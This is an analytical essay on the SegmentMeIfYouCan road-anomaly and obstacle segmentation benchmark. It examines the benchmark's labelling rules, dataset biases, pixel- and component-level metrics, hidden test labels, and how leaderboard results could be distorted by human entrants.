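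The rewording probably had little effect on the labels themselves, and the November text seems to describe the same practice in different words. Both versions of the paper give the anomalous share of pixels as 13.8% and the normal share as 82.2%, so the void share did not noticeably change either. The number of regions rose from 259 to 262. Images with only vehicles rose from 22 to 23, while those with other objects fell from 12 to 11, perhaps because one image changed groups. The AuPRC of the simplest detector, which uses only the softmax probabilities, changed from 27.9% to 28.0%. If the team had turned many void regions into anomalies, at least some of these figures should have changed more.

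### Gains over the earlier tests

Every anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 was really there when someone took the photograph, so the track avoids the problems of pasted and simulated objects.

The images are also more varied than those in the four earlier test sets that Chan and colleagues compared with their own. They come from around the world, and some show snow. None of the earlier sets has both many kinds of object and many kinds of place.

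RoadAnomaly21 also treats known classes more consistently. A child belongs to the person class and a bicycle to the bicycle class, so neither can be an anomaly. Labels are debatable only when it is unclear whether an object fits a class.

Such arguments mostly concern the vehicles. As with the fire trucks in StreetHazards, a network may have good reason to classify a tractor or a rickshaw as a kind of truck or car. Chan and colleagues report that detectors designed for anomalies did worse on vehicles than on other objects, which they take as a sign that the vehicles are a hard test. They may be right, since a jet ski on a street is plainly unknown. But the result may also partly reflect disagreement about what belongs in the class "car", and the benchmark cannot separate the two explanations.

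### Deciding which unknown objects matter

The labelling rule depends on a main object of interest, which neither version of the paper defines. The summary page describes void as "unknown objects in the background", which suggests that position matters. The November paper refers to the objects that matter in a street scene. These two tests can give different answers, for example for a cow far away in a field. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain errors, but unlike Cordts and colleagues for Cityscapes, they did not publish how often annotators agreed. Three reviewers can catch a sloppy outline, but without a written criterion they have little basis for deciding whether a chair is important.

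*Panoptic Anomalies In Context (PANIC)*, a dataset from a different group at the University of Bonn, avoids this decision. It uses the same 19 classes to define what is normal. For everything else, its makers recorded what each thing is and which pixels belong to it, so nobody had to pick out the important objects first. This takes more work, and for driving it has the drawback that a detector can lose points for missing things, such as parasols, that no driver would care about.

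The void label in RoadAnomaly21 is a reasonable compromise because it covers only 4% of the pixels. It could affect the region counts more, since even a tiny parasol would count as a whole region if it were labeled an anomaly. Nobody outside the team can check how much more, because the test labels are private.

### A sample dominated by animals

The paper calls the images a random sample of openly licensed street pictures with at least one anomaly, but also says people selected them by hand. Even a random sample of such pictures would reflect what people like to photograph and share. People are probably more likely to photograph an elephant on the road than a lost mattress. This may explain why 59 images show only animals and 11 show only other objects.

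Because of this imbalance, a detector that is good at finding animals can get a high score even if it often misses everything else, and 11 images are too few to show reliably how well it detects cones, tents and similar things. The obstacle track partly compensates with objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

Animals are also common in other photo collections. The benchmark allows teams to train on out-of-distribution (OoD) data, meaning extra images of objects outside the Cityscapes classes. The best detector in the 2021 paper used images from COCO, a general photo collection that includes horses, sheep and cows, and did much better on the animal pictures than on the rest. Sheep are outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, but they were hardly new to this detector. The anomaly track therefore tests whether a detector can find objects outside those classes, which is a weaker test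 than whether it can find objects absent from all its training data.

### Photographs taken by people, not by cars

A camera in a car records whatever is in front of it, usually from windscreen height, while a person with a camera walks up to the subject, chooses an angle and waits for a good moment. As a result, anomalies take up 13.83% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21, about 60 times the 0.23% in the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set, whose images come from a camera in a car. The objects in the Fishyscapes images are also mostly near the centre, while those in RoadAnomaly21 can be anywhere. A good result on the anomaly track is therefore better evidence that a method can detect large, close objects than small, distant ones, which a fast car would need to notice in time.

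The surroundings differ from the training images too. According to Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*, the recordings were made by day in spring, summer and autumn, in good or medium weather. A network trained on them has had no snowy streets to learn from, so it may give snow as high an anomaly score as an animal standing in it. Chan and colleagues observed that detectors based on the statistics of Cityscapes images tend to perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings.

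This makes the test more realistic in one respect, because cars also drive in places that look nothing like their training data. But it makes a low score harder to interpret. A detector may have missed the animal, or it may have detected it and also flagged half of the snowy road. The second kind of failure should be rarer with ordinary car recordings from a single city, like the PANIC images from Bonn. RoadAnomaly21 is more varied than such recordings, but its images show views that few car cameras would have.

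## The obstacle track and scoring only the road

The team took the photos for the obstacle track themselves instead of searching the web. They put objects on roads in Switzerland and Germany, photographed them from different distances, and labelled the road and the objects on it.

### The 327 images of RoadObstacle21

The scored part of the track's dataset, RoadObstacle21, has 327 images of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The team took 222 of them for the benchmark. The other 105 come from a dataset that Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*.

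For obstacles, Chan and colleagues used whatever objects they had available that could plausibly end up on a street. They count 31 types of object and 388 obstacle regions, about 1.2 per image. They acknowledge that both the streets and the objects are heavily biased towards Europe.

The obstacles are small. The average region covers 0.10% of the image, or about 2,070 pixels (roughly a 45 by 45 square). Sizes range from 18 to 77,435 pixels.

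Each image shows its obstacles at a single distance. Where several images show the same scene, the team made sure the distance changes noticeably from one to the next. Chan and colleagues compare one of their sequences, which contributes at most six images to the test, with one from Lost and Found, which contributes 18.

They also sort the images by road surface and surroundings:

| Scene | Images |
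|---|---|
| Sun reflecting off a wet road | 72 |
| Grey asphalt in a village and a forest | 66 |
| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 |
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 40 |
| Brick road | 39 |
| Gravel road | 33 |
| Motorway with a side railing | 30 |

These seven groups add up to 327 images, and none of them is a night scene. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* likewise describes seven road types, all recorded by day. But the overview table in the benchmark paper lists eight scenes for the same 327 images and includes night among the conditions. The table may count a group that combines two places, such as the village and the forest, as two scenes. The mention of night probably refers to a separate set of 85 images taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms. *Datasets* includes this set in its total of 412 test images.

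Chan and colleagues left the 85 images out of their main experiments because they differ so much from the detectors' training data. Bad weather made a large difference in the 2020 dataset, which had 105 daylight images and 55 from a snowfall, in which flakes in the air can cause false alarms and a drop of water on the lens can hide part of the scene. One detector that Lis and colleagues tested had an average precision of 70.8% in daylight and 0.7% in the snow. Their own detector's fell from 85.4% to 54.6%. On all 160 images together, the first detector scored 30.4%, less than half its daylight score. Keeping such images separate makes the main scores easier to interpret, but those scores then apply only to daylight.

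### What counts as an obstacle

The labelling rule has three parts:

- **Not obstacle** is the drivable area. It includes parts that look different from the rest of the road, such as cracks, fallen leaves and wet patches.
- **Obstacle** is any object that has drivable road all around it in the picture.
- **Void** is everything outside the road, as well as gaps inside obstacles. The SegmentMeIfYouCan summary page shows a basket on the road, where the basket is an obstacle and the gap in it is void.

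In the April 2021 version of the paper, Chan and colleagues based the labels for both tracks on the 19 Cityscapes classes. In November they described the obstacle labels as distinguishing drivable from non-drivable area, whatever kind of object is in the way.

The first part of the rule makes the test harder, because a detector that flags anything unusual will also flag cracks and puddles, which count as false alarms. This is reasonable, since a car that brakes for wet leaves could cause an accident.

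The rule leaves some cases open. Chan and colleagues describe the task in one place as finding any non-drivable region on the road, but their labelling rule refers to objects. A pothole deep enough to break a wheel fits the task description but not the rule. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025), which covers Indian roads, labels deep potholes as anomalies. The rule also gives no minimum height, whereas Pinggera and colleagues left out objects lower than 5 cm. A flat plank is therefore an obstacle in RoadObstacle21 if an annotator regards it as an object and not as part of the surface.

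### Why the organisers score only the road

Lis and colleagues had already restricted scoring to the road in 2020. They argued that a self-driving car locates the road before planning a path and will not deliberately leave the road, so whether a detector flags something in a garden does not affect safety. They also worked with the Fishyscapes organisers to apply the same restriction to the Lost and Found part of that benchmark.

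Scoring only the road also avoids most arguments about background objects. The original Lost and Found data has no labels for unknown objects beyond the road. *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024) points out that researchers therefore have to mask these objects to score a detector fairly. In RoadObstacle21, such objects are already void, regardless of their importance.

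Annotators still have to decide where the road ends, which can be difficult on gravel or next to snow. Lis and colleagues describe the road outlines in their 2020 dataset as approximate. Their software also treated pixels that a segmentation network had labelled "sidewalk" as drivable, because an unusual road surface can look like either road or sidewalk.

About 61% of all pixels in the track are void and so have no effect on any score.

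### Reading a false positive rate when obstacles are rare

Free road covers 39.08% of all pixels in the track and obstacles cover only 0.12%, so even a very small false positive rate can produce many false alarms.

The best detector in the 2021 paper had an FPR95 of 0.8% on this track, meaning that it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the road when it found 95% of the obstacle pixels. An average image has about 2,490 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. At this setting, the detector would correctly flag about 2,360 pixels and wrongly flag about 6,480, or 2.7 false pixels for each correct one. Its precision is

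$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.12}{0.95 \times 0.12 + 0.008 \times 39.08} = \frac{0.114}{0.427} \approx 27\%$$

These are averages over the whole test, so FPR95 does not show whether the false pixels are spread thinly over every image or concentrated in a few difficult ones.

The detector does much better if it may miss a little more. Its best pixel-level F1 score is 79.6%. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, an F1 score that high requires a precision of at least

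$$\frac{0.796}{2 - 0.796} \approx 66\%$$

Most of the false alarms at the 95% setting therefore come from trying to find the last, hardest obstacle pixels. Later detectors produced fewer of these false alarms. Laskar and colleagues report that the best FPR95 any method had reached on the track was 0.1%, which by the same formula is a precision of about 74%.

It might seem natural to compare a detector's FPR95 on the two tracks to see which one it finds harder, but this does not work. The best 2021 detector had an FPR95 of 15.0% on the anomaly track, almost 19 times its figure on the obstacle track. But anomalies cover 13.83% of the pixels there and normal surroundings 82.17%, so its precision was

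$$\frac{0.95 \times 13.83}{0.95 \times 13.83 + 0.15 \times 82.17} \approx 52\%$$

That is nearly twice its precision on the obstacle track, despite the much higher false positive rate.

The tracks also differ in their normal pixels, which include sky, buildings and trees in the anomaly track but only road in the obstacle track. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 8,000 of the 800,000 normal road pixels in an image of two million pixels. If only the road counts, its false positive rate is 1%. If the other 1.2 million pixels also counted as normal and the detector flagged none of them, the rate would fall to 0.4%, even though it made the same errors on the road. If it flagged a tenth of them, the rate would rise to 6.4%. FPR95 is therefore useful for comparing detectors within one track, but not for comparing the tracks.

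### Mistakes beyond the edge of the road

The obstacle track doesn't penalize a detector for flagging trees, houses or clouds. Work by Laskar and colleagues helps show how much this matters. They labelled both the anomalies and the 19 Cityscapes classes, so they could score the same images twice, once over the whole scene and once with everything except the road and the anomalies set to void.

Both evaluations contain the same anomalies, and the whole-scene version only adds normal pixels outside the road. If a detector scored all the added pixels lower than the anomalies, its average precision would stay the same, so any drop must come from high scores outside the road. The table shows the average precision of four detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested on the dataset's 980 single images.

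| Detector | Road only | Whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 92.3% | 11.4% |
| DaCUP | 86.0% | 5.2% |
| RbA, with OoD data | 76.1% | 56.4% |
| UNO, with OoD data | 66.3% | 55.5% |

PixOOD ranked first of eleven detectors on the road and ninth on the whole scene, so scoring only the road can change which detector ranks best as well as the scores themselves. The drop may be a different size on RoadObstacle21, because Indian streets have more traffic and roadside shops that can cause false alarms, and Laskar and colleagues also label anomalies up to two metres from the road.

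Lis and colleagues assume that the car ignores everything outside the road, which would make false alarms in the trees harmless. But the car must then know where the road is. They tested their own detector with the true outline of the road and with one predicted by a segmentation network. With the predicted outline, average precision on the hidden Lost and Found images of Fishyscapes fell from 91.3% to 84.8%, and FPR95 rose from 1.0% to 99.1%.

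The network had missed part of the road in some images, and the detector did not look for obstacles there. Detecting 95% of the obstacle pixels required a threshold so low that the detector flagged almost the entire road. Lis and colleagues argue that missing these obstacles is still safe, because a car will not drive into an area it does not recognise as road. This seems right for collisions with those obstacles, but a car that recognises too little road might stop unnecessarily.

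The opposite mistake, labeling a ditch as road, could be more dangerous because the car may plan a path through it. The obstacle track doesn't measure this error, because the ditch is void. Participants can submit scores for the whole image without showing that their system can tell road from ditch.

The track also leaves out objects at the edge of the road, such as a pallet lying half on the kerb, because the team placed each obstacle where road surrounds it in the picture. This made the labels simpler, but cargo that falls from a truck can just as well end up against a kerb or crash barrier.

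### Known objects are missing from the test

The obstacle task is meant to cover known objects too, but every obstacle in the images would also count as an anomaly, so detectors never have to find cars, pedestrians or bicycles. In practice, the track tests only whether a detector can find unknown objects on the road.

Chan and colleagues say they removed the images with known objects from Lost and Found because most of the detectors they tested were designed to find unfamiliar objects, and they wanted to apply these detectors to the obstacle task without changes. They probably chose the objects for RoadObstacle21 for the same reason, since a test full of parked cars would have given these detectors low scores for working as designed.

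Another reason to concentrate on unusual objects, according to Lis and colleagues, is that an ordinary segmentation network already recognises cars and pedestrians, so a second detector is needed only for the rest. When they used the network alone and treated every group of non-road pixels surrounded by road as an obstacle, the average precision on their daylight images was just 13.4%.

This supports using a second detector, but it does not show that the network finds known objects reliably enough on its own. For example, a person lying in the road looks different from the pedestrians in most training images. The network and the detector might both miss that person, and the obstacle track has no image that would reveal this failure.

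The choice of objects also hides a difference between types of detector. One type flags anything that does not look like road surface. Lis and colleagues trained such a detector by pasting people, vehicles and traffic signs from Cityscapes onto the road as obstacles. Another type flags only what looks unfamiliar, so it may give a stationary car a low score because the network confidently classifies it as a car. The first type fits the stated task better, but the track gives it no extra credit for finding cars.

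Adding people and vehicles would have required a change to the labelling rule as well, because an obstacle must have road all around it in the picture. Consider a flat, straight road, a camera at height $H$, and an object of height $h$ at distance $d$. The line of sight over the top of the object meets the road at distance

$$x = \frac{d \cdot H}{H - h}$$

An object has road above it in the picture only if the road is visible far enough behind it. If a 30 cm box is 10 metres from a camera mounted 1.4 metres above the ground, the road must be visible more than 12.7 metres from the camera, which is common. For a child 1.1 metres tall at the same distance, it must be visible beyond 47 metres. An adult or a van is taller than the camera, so it rises above the horizon, where there is no road. Read literally, the rule suits lost cargo but excludes most standing adults and many vehicles.

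### More kinds of object, but few places

RoadObstacle21 has more than three times as many types of object as Lost and Found but, by Chan and colleagues' count, only eight scenes, compared with 13. That comparison may be unfair to RoadObstacle21, because the 13 scenes seem to include streets that were not meant for testing. The two counts may also rest on different definitions of a scene. By any of these figures, both datasets cover few places.

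SegmentMeIfYouCan mainly argues that the roads in its images differ more from each other and from the training data than those in Lost and Found. Lost and Found shows urban streets much like those in Cityscapes, which is why Lis and colleagues started collecting their own images. The benchmark results support the argument. One existing detector, learned embedding density, looks for image features that are rare in Cityscapes. Its average precision was 71.7% on the hidden Lost and Found images of Fishyscapes but only 2.3% on the new daylight images, because it treated unfamiliar road surfaces as anomalies. The detector by Lis and colleagues, given the true road outline, scored 91.3% on the Lost and Found images and 85.4% on the new ones.

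Chan and colleagues add that 31 object types produce many more combinations of object and surroundings than nine do. The varying distances also spread the obstacles over more of the image. Obstacles in Lost and Found are more concentrated, so a detector could benefit from learning where they usually appear.

Still, with so few places, it is hard to tell why a detector fails. If all 33 gravel images come from one road, a low score on them could be due to the gravel, the light that day or the objects the team put there. Separating these causes would require several gravel roads and the same objects on other surfaces.

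The roads are also empty apart from the obstacles. Laskar and colleagues list the clutter in RoadObstacle21 as "none" and criticise earlier datasets for using simple settings such as empty roads and parking areas. On a busy street, other vehicles can hide part of a box until the car is close to it.

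## Keeping the test labels hidden

Anyone can download the test images for both tracks, but only the organisers have the labels. Entrants run their detectors on the images and send in the results for scoring. Chan and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep researchers from tuning their methods to the test objects, as public labels had allowed.

### How the organisers score an entry

The images are on Zenodo, a public data repository, and the scoring code is on GitHub. The project's summary page includes a short sample program that runs the entrant's detector on each test image and writes the anomaly scores to files. The entrant submits these files, and the organisers compare them with the private labels and add the results to a public leaderboard. If the entrant submits no masks, the scoring code makes them from the scores, using a threshold and a minimum region size that depend on the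 test labels.

The test images are public, which makes it easier to take part. Unlike in Fishyscapes, entrants run the detector on their own computers and submit only its output, so the organisers cannot check how they produced the results.

In their paper, Chan and colleagues set no limit on how often a team may enter, but they ask that nobody train on the test images. The summary page refers entrants to the project's website for further instructions.

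WildDash, which also publishes its test images and hides the labels, has stricter rules. A team may submit only three times in total, although the organisers free up places by archiving older entries. The team cannot change an entry after the organisers accept it, and it must use the same settings for every image. Training on the test images counts as cheating, whether the team draws its own labels for them or uses none. The organisers remove such entries and may ban the people or institutes responsible.

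### Free choice of network and training data

Chan and colleagues recommend a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, but entrants may use any network and any training data. They may use out-of-distribution (OoD) data to show a detector unfamiliar objects and to prepare it for surroundings unlike those in Cityscapes. The results tables in the 2021 paper mark the detectors that needed such data.

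All entries are scored against the same hidden labels, but they can start from very different networks. SynBoost, which extends the 2019 image resynthesis detector with measures of the network's uncertainty, scored an AuPRC of 56.4% on the anomaly track, against 52.3% for image resynthesis. But SynBoost also used out-of-distribution data and a network that scored 90.3% on ordinary Cityscapes segmentation, while image resynthesis used one that scored 79.9%. It is therefore unclear how much of SynBoost's small lead comes from the uncertainty measures.

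Because participants can freely choose their training data, they could also train on test images by accident. The anomaly images come from the web, so a very large collection of web images may include some of them. A network trained on such a collection would not have had access to the hidden labels, but the objects in those test images would no longer be new to it.

### Two small samples with labels

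The team published 10 extra anomaly images with 16 labelled regions, and 30 extra obstacle images with 45 labelled regions, so that entrants can check that a detector works with the scoring code. The paper lists the scores of its own detectors on these images, and the benchmark code includes some of those detectors, so an entrant can run one and compare its scores with the published ones.

Chan and colleagues say that the samples show scenes and objects similar to those in the test sets but are not representative, because the samples contain few kinds of road surface and obstacle. They advise against fine-tuning on the samples. The AuPRC scores of five detectors show why. Two of the detectors are road inpainting, which Lis and colleagues introduced in 2020, and maximized entropy, which trains a network to be uncertain about objects from COCO.

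| Detector | Obstacle sample | Obstacle test | Anomaly sample | Anomaly test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 43.4% | 15.7% | 40.4% | 28.0% |
| Image resynthesis | 70.3% | 37.2% | 76.4% | 52.3% |
| Road inpainting | 90.4% | 52.6% | not tested | not tested |
| SynBoost | 81.4% | 70.3% | 68.8% | 56.4% |
| Maximized entropy | 94.4% | 85.1% | 80.7% | 85.5% |

All eleven detectors in the paper scored higher on the obstacle sample than on the obstacle test, and maximum softmax scored almost three times as high. The ranking also changed, which makes the samples a poor guide for choosing the best detector. Road inpainting was 9 points ahead of SynBoost on the obstacle sample but about 18 points behind it on the test. Image resynthesis was about 8 points ahead of SynBoost on the anomaly sample but 4 points behind it on the test.

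Differences in road surface probably explain much of the drop for road inpainting. Within the test set, its AuPRC is 93.5% on both grey asphalt and brick, but 21.0% on the cracked road and 29.4% on the wet road with reflections. If the 30 sample images contain few difficult surfaces, they will make this detector look much better than it is.

Chance also matters more with so few objects. If an object counts as found when its sIoU exceeds 0.25, maximized entropy misses one of the 16 objects in the anomaly sample, or 6%, and one more miss would have doubled that rate. In the test set it misses 85 of 262, or 32%.

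FPR95 is even less reliable on the samples. Road inpainting has the second-best AuPRC on the obstacle sample but the worst FPR95, at 98.9%. The sample has only 45 obstacles, so one or two close to the camera can easily contain more than 5% of all obstacle pixels. If a detector misses those, it has to flag nearly the whole road to reach 95% recall.

### Testing the parts of a detector

Researchers often run ablation studies, in which they remove one part of a detector at a time and score each variant to see what that part contributes. When the test labels are hidden, they must either submit every variant to the organisers or use another dataset, such as the labelled sample.

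In a later version of their paper on road inpainting, Lis and colleagues used the obstacle sample and the public Lost and Found data for this, and marked which scores came from the sample and which from the test. Their detector erases patches of road, fills them in from the surroundings and compares the result with the original photograph. Its average precision was 91.0% on the sample and 67.5% on the test.

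Removing the filling-in step lowered the detector's score on the sample by 1.1 points, to 89.9%. Lis and colleagues took this as confirmation that the step is important, but the drop is small, and the full detector scores 23.5 points higher on the sample than on the test. Mean component F1 fell more clearly on the sample, from 60.0% to 54.7%, but on the much larger Lost and Found test set it rose slightly without the step, from 54.0% to 54.6%. These results are weak evidence that the filling-in step helps on new roads.

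### Sample scores under the benchmark's name

In pytorch-ood, a library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the datasets called RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 load only the 10 and 30 labelled sample images, which makes them easy to confuse with the test sets. The paper *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* is similar in this respect, according to a note in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.smiyc* that also gives the image counts.

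A score reported for "RoadObstacle21" can therefore refer to 30 images or to 327. Maximum softmax has an AuPRC of 43.4% on the 30 sample images and 15.7% on the 327 test images. Comparing one paper's sample score with another's test score could make an ordinary detector look like a large advance. The safest way to tell which set a paper used is to check the number of images or whether the organisers calculated the score.

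### Older images with public labels

Some of the anomaly labels were already public in an earlier form. Of the 100 anomaly images, 68 were new, and the other 32 presumably came from the 2019 RoadAnomaly dataset. EPFL offers that dataset for download with labels for every pixel and says it is now part of the benchmark.

The figure of 32 is not in the paper, and it conflicts with the stated collection period for the anomaly images, which begins in August 2019, four months after the older dataset appeared. Chan and colleagues probably meant those dates to cover only the new images. Both datasets list their image sources, so anyone could check the overlap picture by picture.

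The old labels lack the later corrections and the void label, but they still show where most of the anomalies are.

A rough calculation shows how much this could be worth to a cheat. Suppose someone gives the highest scores to the known anomalies in the 32 images, the lowest scores to everything else in those images, and random scores to the other 68. Assume that the old labels are accurate and that the 32 images have the same mix of pixels as the whole test, with 5.94 normal pixels for each anomalous one. The first 32% of recall then comes with perfect precision. If $t$ is the share of pixels flagged in the other 68 images, the total is

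$$\text{AuPRC} = 0.32 + 0.68 \int_0^1 \frac{0.32 + 0.68\,t}{0.32 + 0.68\,t + 0.68 \cdot 5.94\,t} \; dt \approx 0.53$$

This cheat would score about 53%, slightly more than image resynthesis but far less than maximized entropy. Deliberate cheating of this kind seems unlikely because it would not top the 2021 ranking. A researcher is more likely to tune a detector on the 2019 dataset without realising that it contains about a third of the test images.

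The obstacle track has a similar overlap. Its 105 older images, also 32% of its test set, come from the 2020 dataset by Lis and colleagues. They promised to make the dataset public, but it is unclear whether they released the labels.

They had also used the images while developing road inpainting. For example, they added noise to the training images and blurred the input, and found that both steps improved results on these 105 images but slightly worsened them on Lost and Found. The 2020 detector scored 84.7% on the 105 images when it had to find the road itself. Road inpainting scores 52.6% on all 327 of the benchmark's test images. The gap could arise because the new images are harder, or because the design suited the older ones.

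The organisers could see all the labels, and they also entered their own detectors. Two of them, Robin Chan and Matthias Rottmann, developed Maximized entropy with a colleague, and it had the highest AuPRC on both tracks in 2021. They may well have developed it without using the test labels, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

### Labelling the public images oneself

Because the test labels are hidden, entrants cannot train on them or use them to calculate test scores when choosing a detector's settings. But entrants can see the test images and could label them themselves. Cordts and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half to label all the classes in a street image, and outlining only the anomalies should take less. At one hour per image, one person could label the 100 anomaly images in two and a half working weeks.

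The hand-drawn masks would differ from the official labels in places, especially where the annotators had to choose between anomaly and void, but they would still be good enough to train on. A dishonest entrant could even submit them as a detector's output. The organisers might suspect a very high score, but they do not run the detector themselves and so could not tell from the files alone.

A researcher can also tune a detector to the test images in less obvious ways, without drawing any labels. For example, they can look at its output on those images, notice that it flags wet leaves, and adjust it until it stops. Chan and colleagues' request not to train on the images does not clearly cover this.

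### Choosing the best of many entries

Repeated entries can distort the ranking even if everyone is honest. Suppose a team has several versions of a detector that are equally good, but whose scores vary by chance around a true value $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected best of $k$ scores is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \mu + m_k\,\sigma, \qquad m_3 \approx 0.85, \quad m_{20} \approx 1.87$$

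If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 entries would look about 3.7 points better than it really is. With three entries, the most that WildDash allows, it would look about 1.7 points better. Both figures should be smaller in practice, because versions of the same detector tend to succeed and fail on the same images.

A limit on entries per team does not fully solve this problem, because the same selection happens between teams. If 20 teams each enter once, the leading score probably still includes some luck, and other researchers will build on the leading method. Chan and colleagues warn that, even with hidden labels, the research community may design methods that overfit the benchmark.

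Detailed feedback can also reveal the labels. WildDash shows visual comparisons with the true labels only for its validation images, because showing them for the test images would let people reconstruct the hidden labels. Numerical results can reveal labels too. If they include the number of missed objects, as the tables in the 2021 paper do, an entrant could submit the same masks twice, with one region added the second time. If the number falls, the added region covers an anomaly. Recovering the labels this way would take many submissions, so even a generous limit on submissions would make it impractical.

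### Labels that outsiders cannot check

Chan and colleagues could point out mistakes in Lost and Found and BDD-Anomaly because those labels are public, but outsiders cannot examine the SegmentMeIfYouCan test labels. If a detector gets an unexpectedly low score, its makers cannot tell whether it missed an object or the annotators made a mistake. The team says it will track any corrections as new versions on Zenodo, but it has to find most of the errors itself.

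Because the labels are hidden, outsiders cannot recalculate the test scores, so Chan and colleagues publish the scoring code and the sample results. They also wrote that the hidden labels ruled out using the data for any other task. *OoDIS* (2024) has since extended existing anomaly benchmarks to finding individual objects, and its *Datasets* page includes both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. OoDIS takes entries through its own competition on the contest platform CodaLab, according to *Submit Your Method*.

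## Scoring whole regions instead of pixels

In addition to the pixel-level measures, SegmentMeIfYouCan counts how many anomalous regions a detector finds, how many it misses and how many false ones it reports. Chan and colleagues argue that in practice it is very important to detect every anomalous region, however few pixels it covers. Counting regions requires turning anomaly scores into a mask, so the counts also depend on the threshold used to make the mask and on a filter that deletes small predictions.

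### Components

A component is a connected group of pixels with the same label, where two pixels are neighbours if they share a side or a corner. True components come from the ground truth, and predicted components come from the detector's mask.

A component often matches one object, but the overlapping sheep form a single region. Predicted components match objects even less reliably, because a few wrong pixels can merge or split them. If a detector marks two boxes correctly but also flags a thin strip of road between them, its mask has one component where the ground truth has two. If it misses a narrow band across the middle of a cow, the mask has two components where the ground truth has one. A useful score should not change much in either case.

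### Measuring how well a detector covers a region

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that two regions share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. It reacts strongly to merged and split components. Suppose two true components of 100 pixels each lie close together, and one predicted component of 220 pixels covers both completely, with 20 wrong pixels between and around them. For each true component,

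$$\text{IoU} = \frac{100}{220} \approx 0.45$$

If a component counts as found only when its IoU is above 0.5, the detector has missed both components, even though it flagged all of their pixels.

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses an adjusted version, sIoU. Chan and colleagues took it from a 2020 paper by Matthias Rottmann and others, who calculated it for predicted components. The benchmark calculates it for the true ones. Let $k$ be a true component, $\hat{K}(k)$ all the predicted components that touch $k$, taken together, and $A(k)$ the pixels of all the other true components. Then

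$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels of $k$ that the detector found. The denominator is the union of $k$ and the predictions that touch it, without the pixels that belong to other true components. In the example, this removes the 100 pixels of the neighbouring component:

$$\text{sIoU} = \frac{100}{220 - 100} \approx 0.83$$

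Splitting a prediction into pieces also doesn't lower the score in itself, because $\hat{K}(k)$ joins all the pieces. If the detector finds a 100-pixel component as two pieces of 45 pixels each, the component's sIoU is 0.9.

Chan and colleagues show a real case in which one prediction covers two true components, one larger than the other. The adjustment raises the larger component's score from 68% to 87% and the smaller one's from 22% to 68%. With a threshold of 50%, the smaller component would count as missed under IoU but found under sIoU. A merged prediction still can't reach a perfect sIoU, because at least one normal pixel always separates two true components.

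### False positives and the F1 score

A detector could get a high sIoU for every true component and still flag dozens of harmless patches elsewhere. For each predicted component $\hat{k}$, the benchmark therefore calculates the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its pixels that are truly anomalous:

$$\text{PPV}(\hat{k}) = \frac{|\hat{k} \cap K(\hat{k})|}{|\hat{k}|}$$

Here $K(\hat{k})$ stands for all the true components that $\hat{k}$ touches. The merged prediction in the example has a PPV of 200/220, or 0.91, while a predicted patch on empty road has a PPV of 0.

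An overlap threshold $\tau$ turns both measures into counts. A true component is a true positive (TP) if its sIoU is above $\tau$, and otherwise a false negative (FN), meaning a miss. A predicted component is a false positive (FP) if its PPV is $\tau$ or lower. The component-level F1 score combines the three counts:

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FN} + \mathrm{FP}}$$

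At $\tau = 0.5$ the example has two true positives and no errors, so its F1 score is 1. If the detector also flags ten separate patches of empty road, the score falls to

$$F_1(0.5) = \frac{2 \cdot 2}{2 \cdot 2 + 0 + 10} \approx 0.29$$

The ten patches lower the score by the same amount whether they cover ten pixels each or ten thousand.

Since any single value of $\tau$ would be arbitrary, the benchmark averages the score over eleven values, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05:

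$$\overline{F_1} = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{\tau \in \{0.25,\, 0.30,\, \dots,\, 0.75\}} F_1(\tau)$$

This mean component F1 is the benchmark's main component-level result. It gives partial credit for imprecise outlines. For example, if an image has one true component with an sIoU of 0.52 and the detector makes no false positives, the component counts as found at six of the eleven thresholds. The mean F1 is then 6/11, or about 0.55.

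### What counting regions changes

In the invented scene with one horse of 50,000 pixels and five boxes of 100 pixels each, a detector that finds only the horse has a pixel-level recall of 99%. At component level, it has one true positive and five misses, which gives an F1 score of 2/7, or 0.29. A detector that finds only the boxes has a pixel-level recall of 1% but a component-level F1 score of 10/11, or 0.91.

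The second figure also shows a limit of the measure. Every component has the same weight, so missing a horse in the lane lowers the score no more than missing a shoebox. Equal weighting prevents large objects from dominating the score, but it does not reflect how dangerous each object is.

The new measures work with any mask, while the earlier object-level score in Lost and Found needed Stixels. They also close the two gaps in the Small Obstacle rules. If a detector marks only ten pixels inside a large stone, the sIoU is close to zero and the stone counts as missed. A 1,000-pixel prediction with only 50 pixels on a brick has a PPV of 0.05, so it is a false positive at all eleven thresholds.

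But false positives are counted by region, so their number depends on how the false pixels are connected. If thin lines joined the ten false patches in the example above, they would form one false component, and the F1 score would rise from 0.29 to 0.80 even though the mask had become slightly worse. A team that submits its own masks could exploit this. The pixel-level scores would not change, because the organisers calculate them from the anomaly scores, not the mask.

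### The case for ignoring the number of objects

Measures for object detection usually lower a detector's score if one prediction covers several objects or several predictions cover one. Chan and colleagues chose not to penalize either case, arguing that for a self-driving car, identifying which regions are anomalous matters more than counting the anomalies. If two boxes lie side by side in the lane, the car has to avoid the area they cover, whether the software detects them as one object or two.

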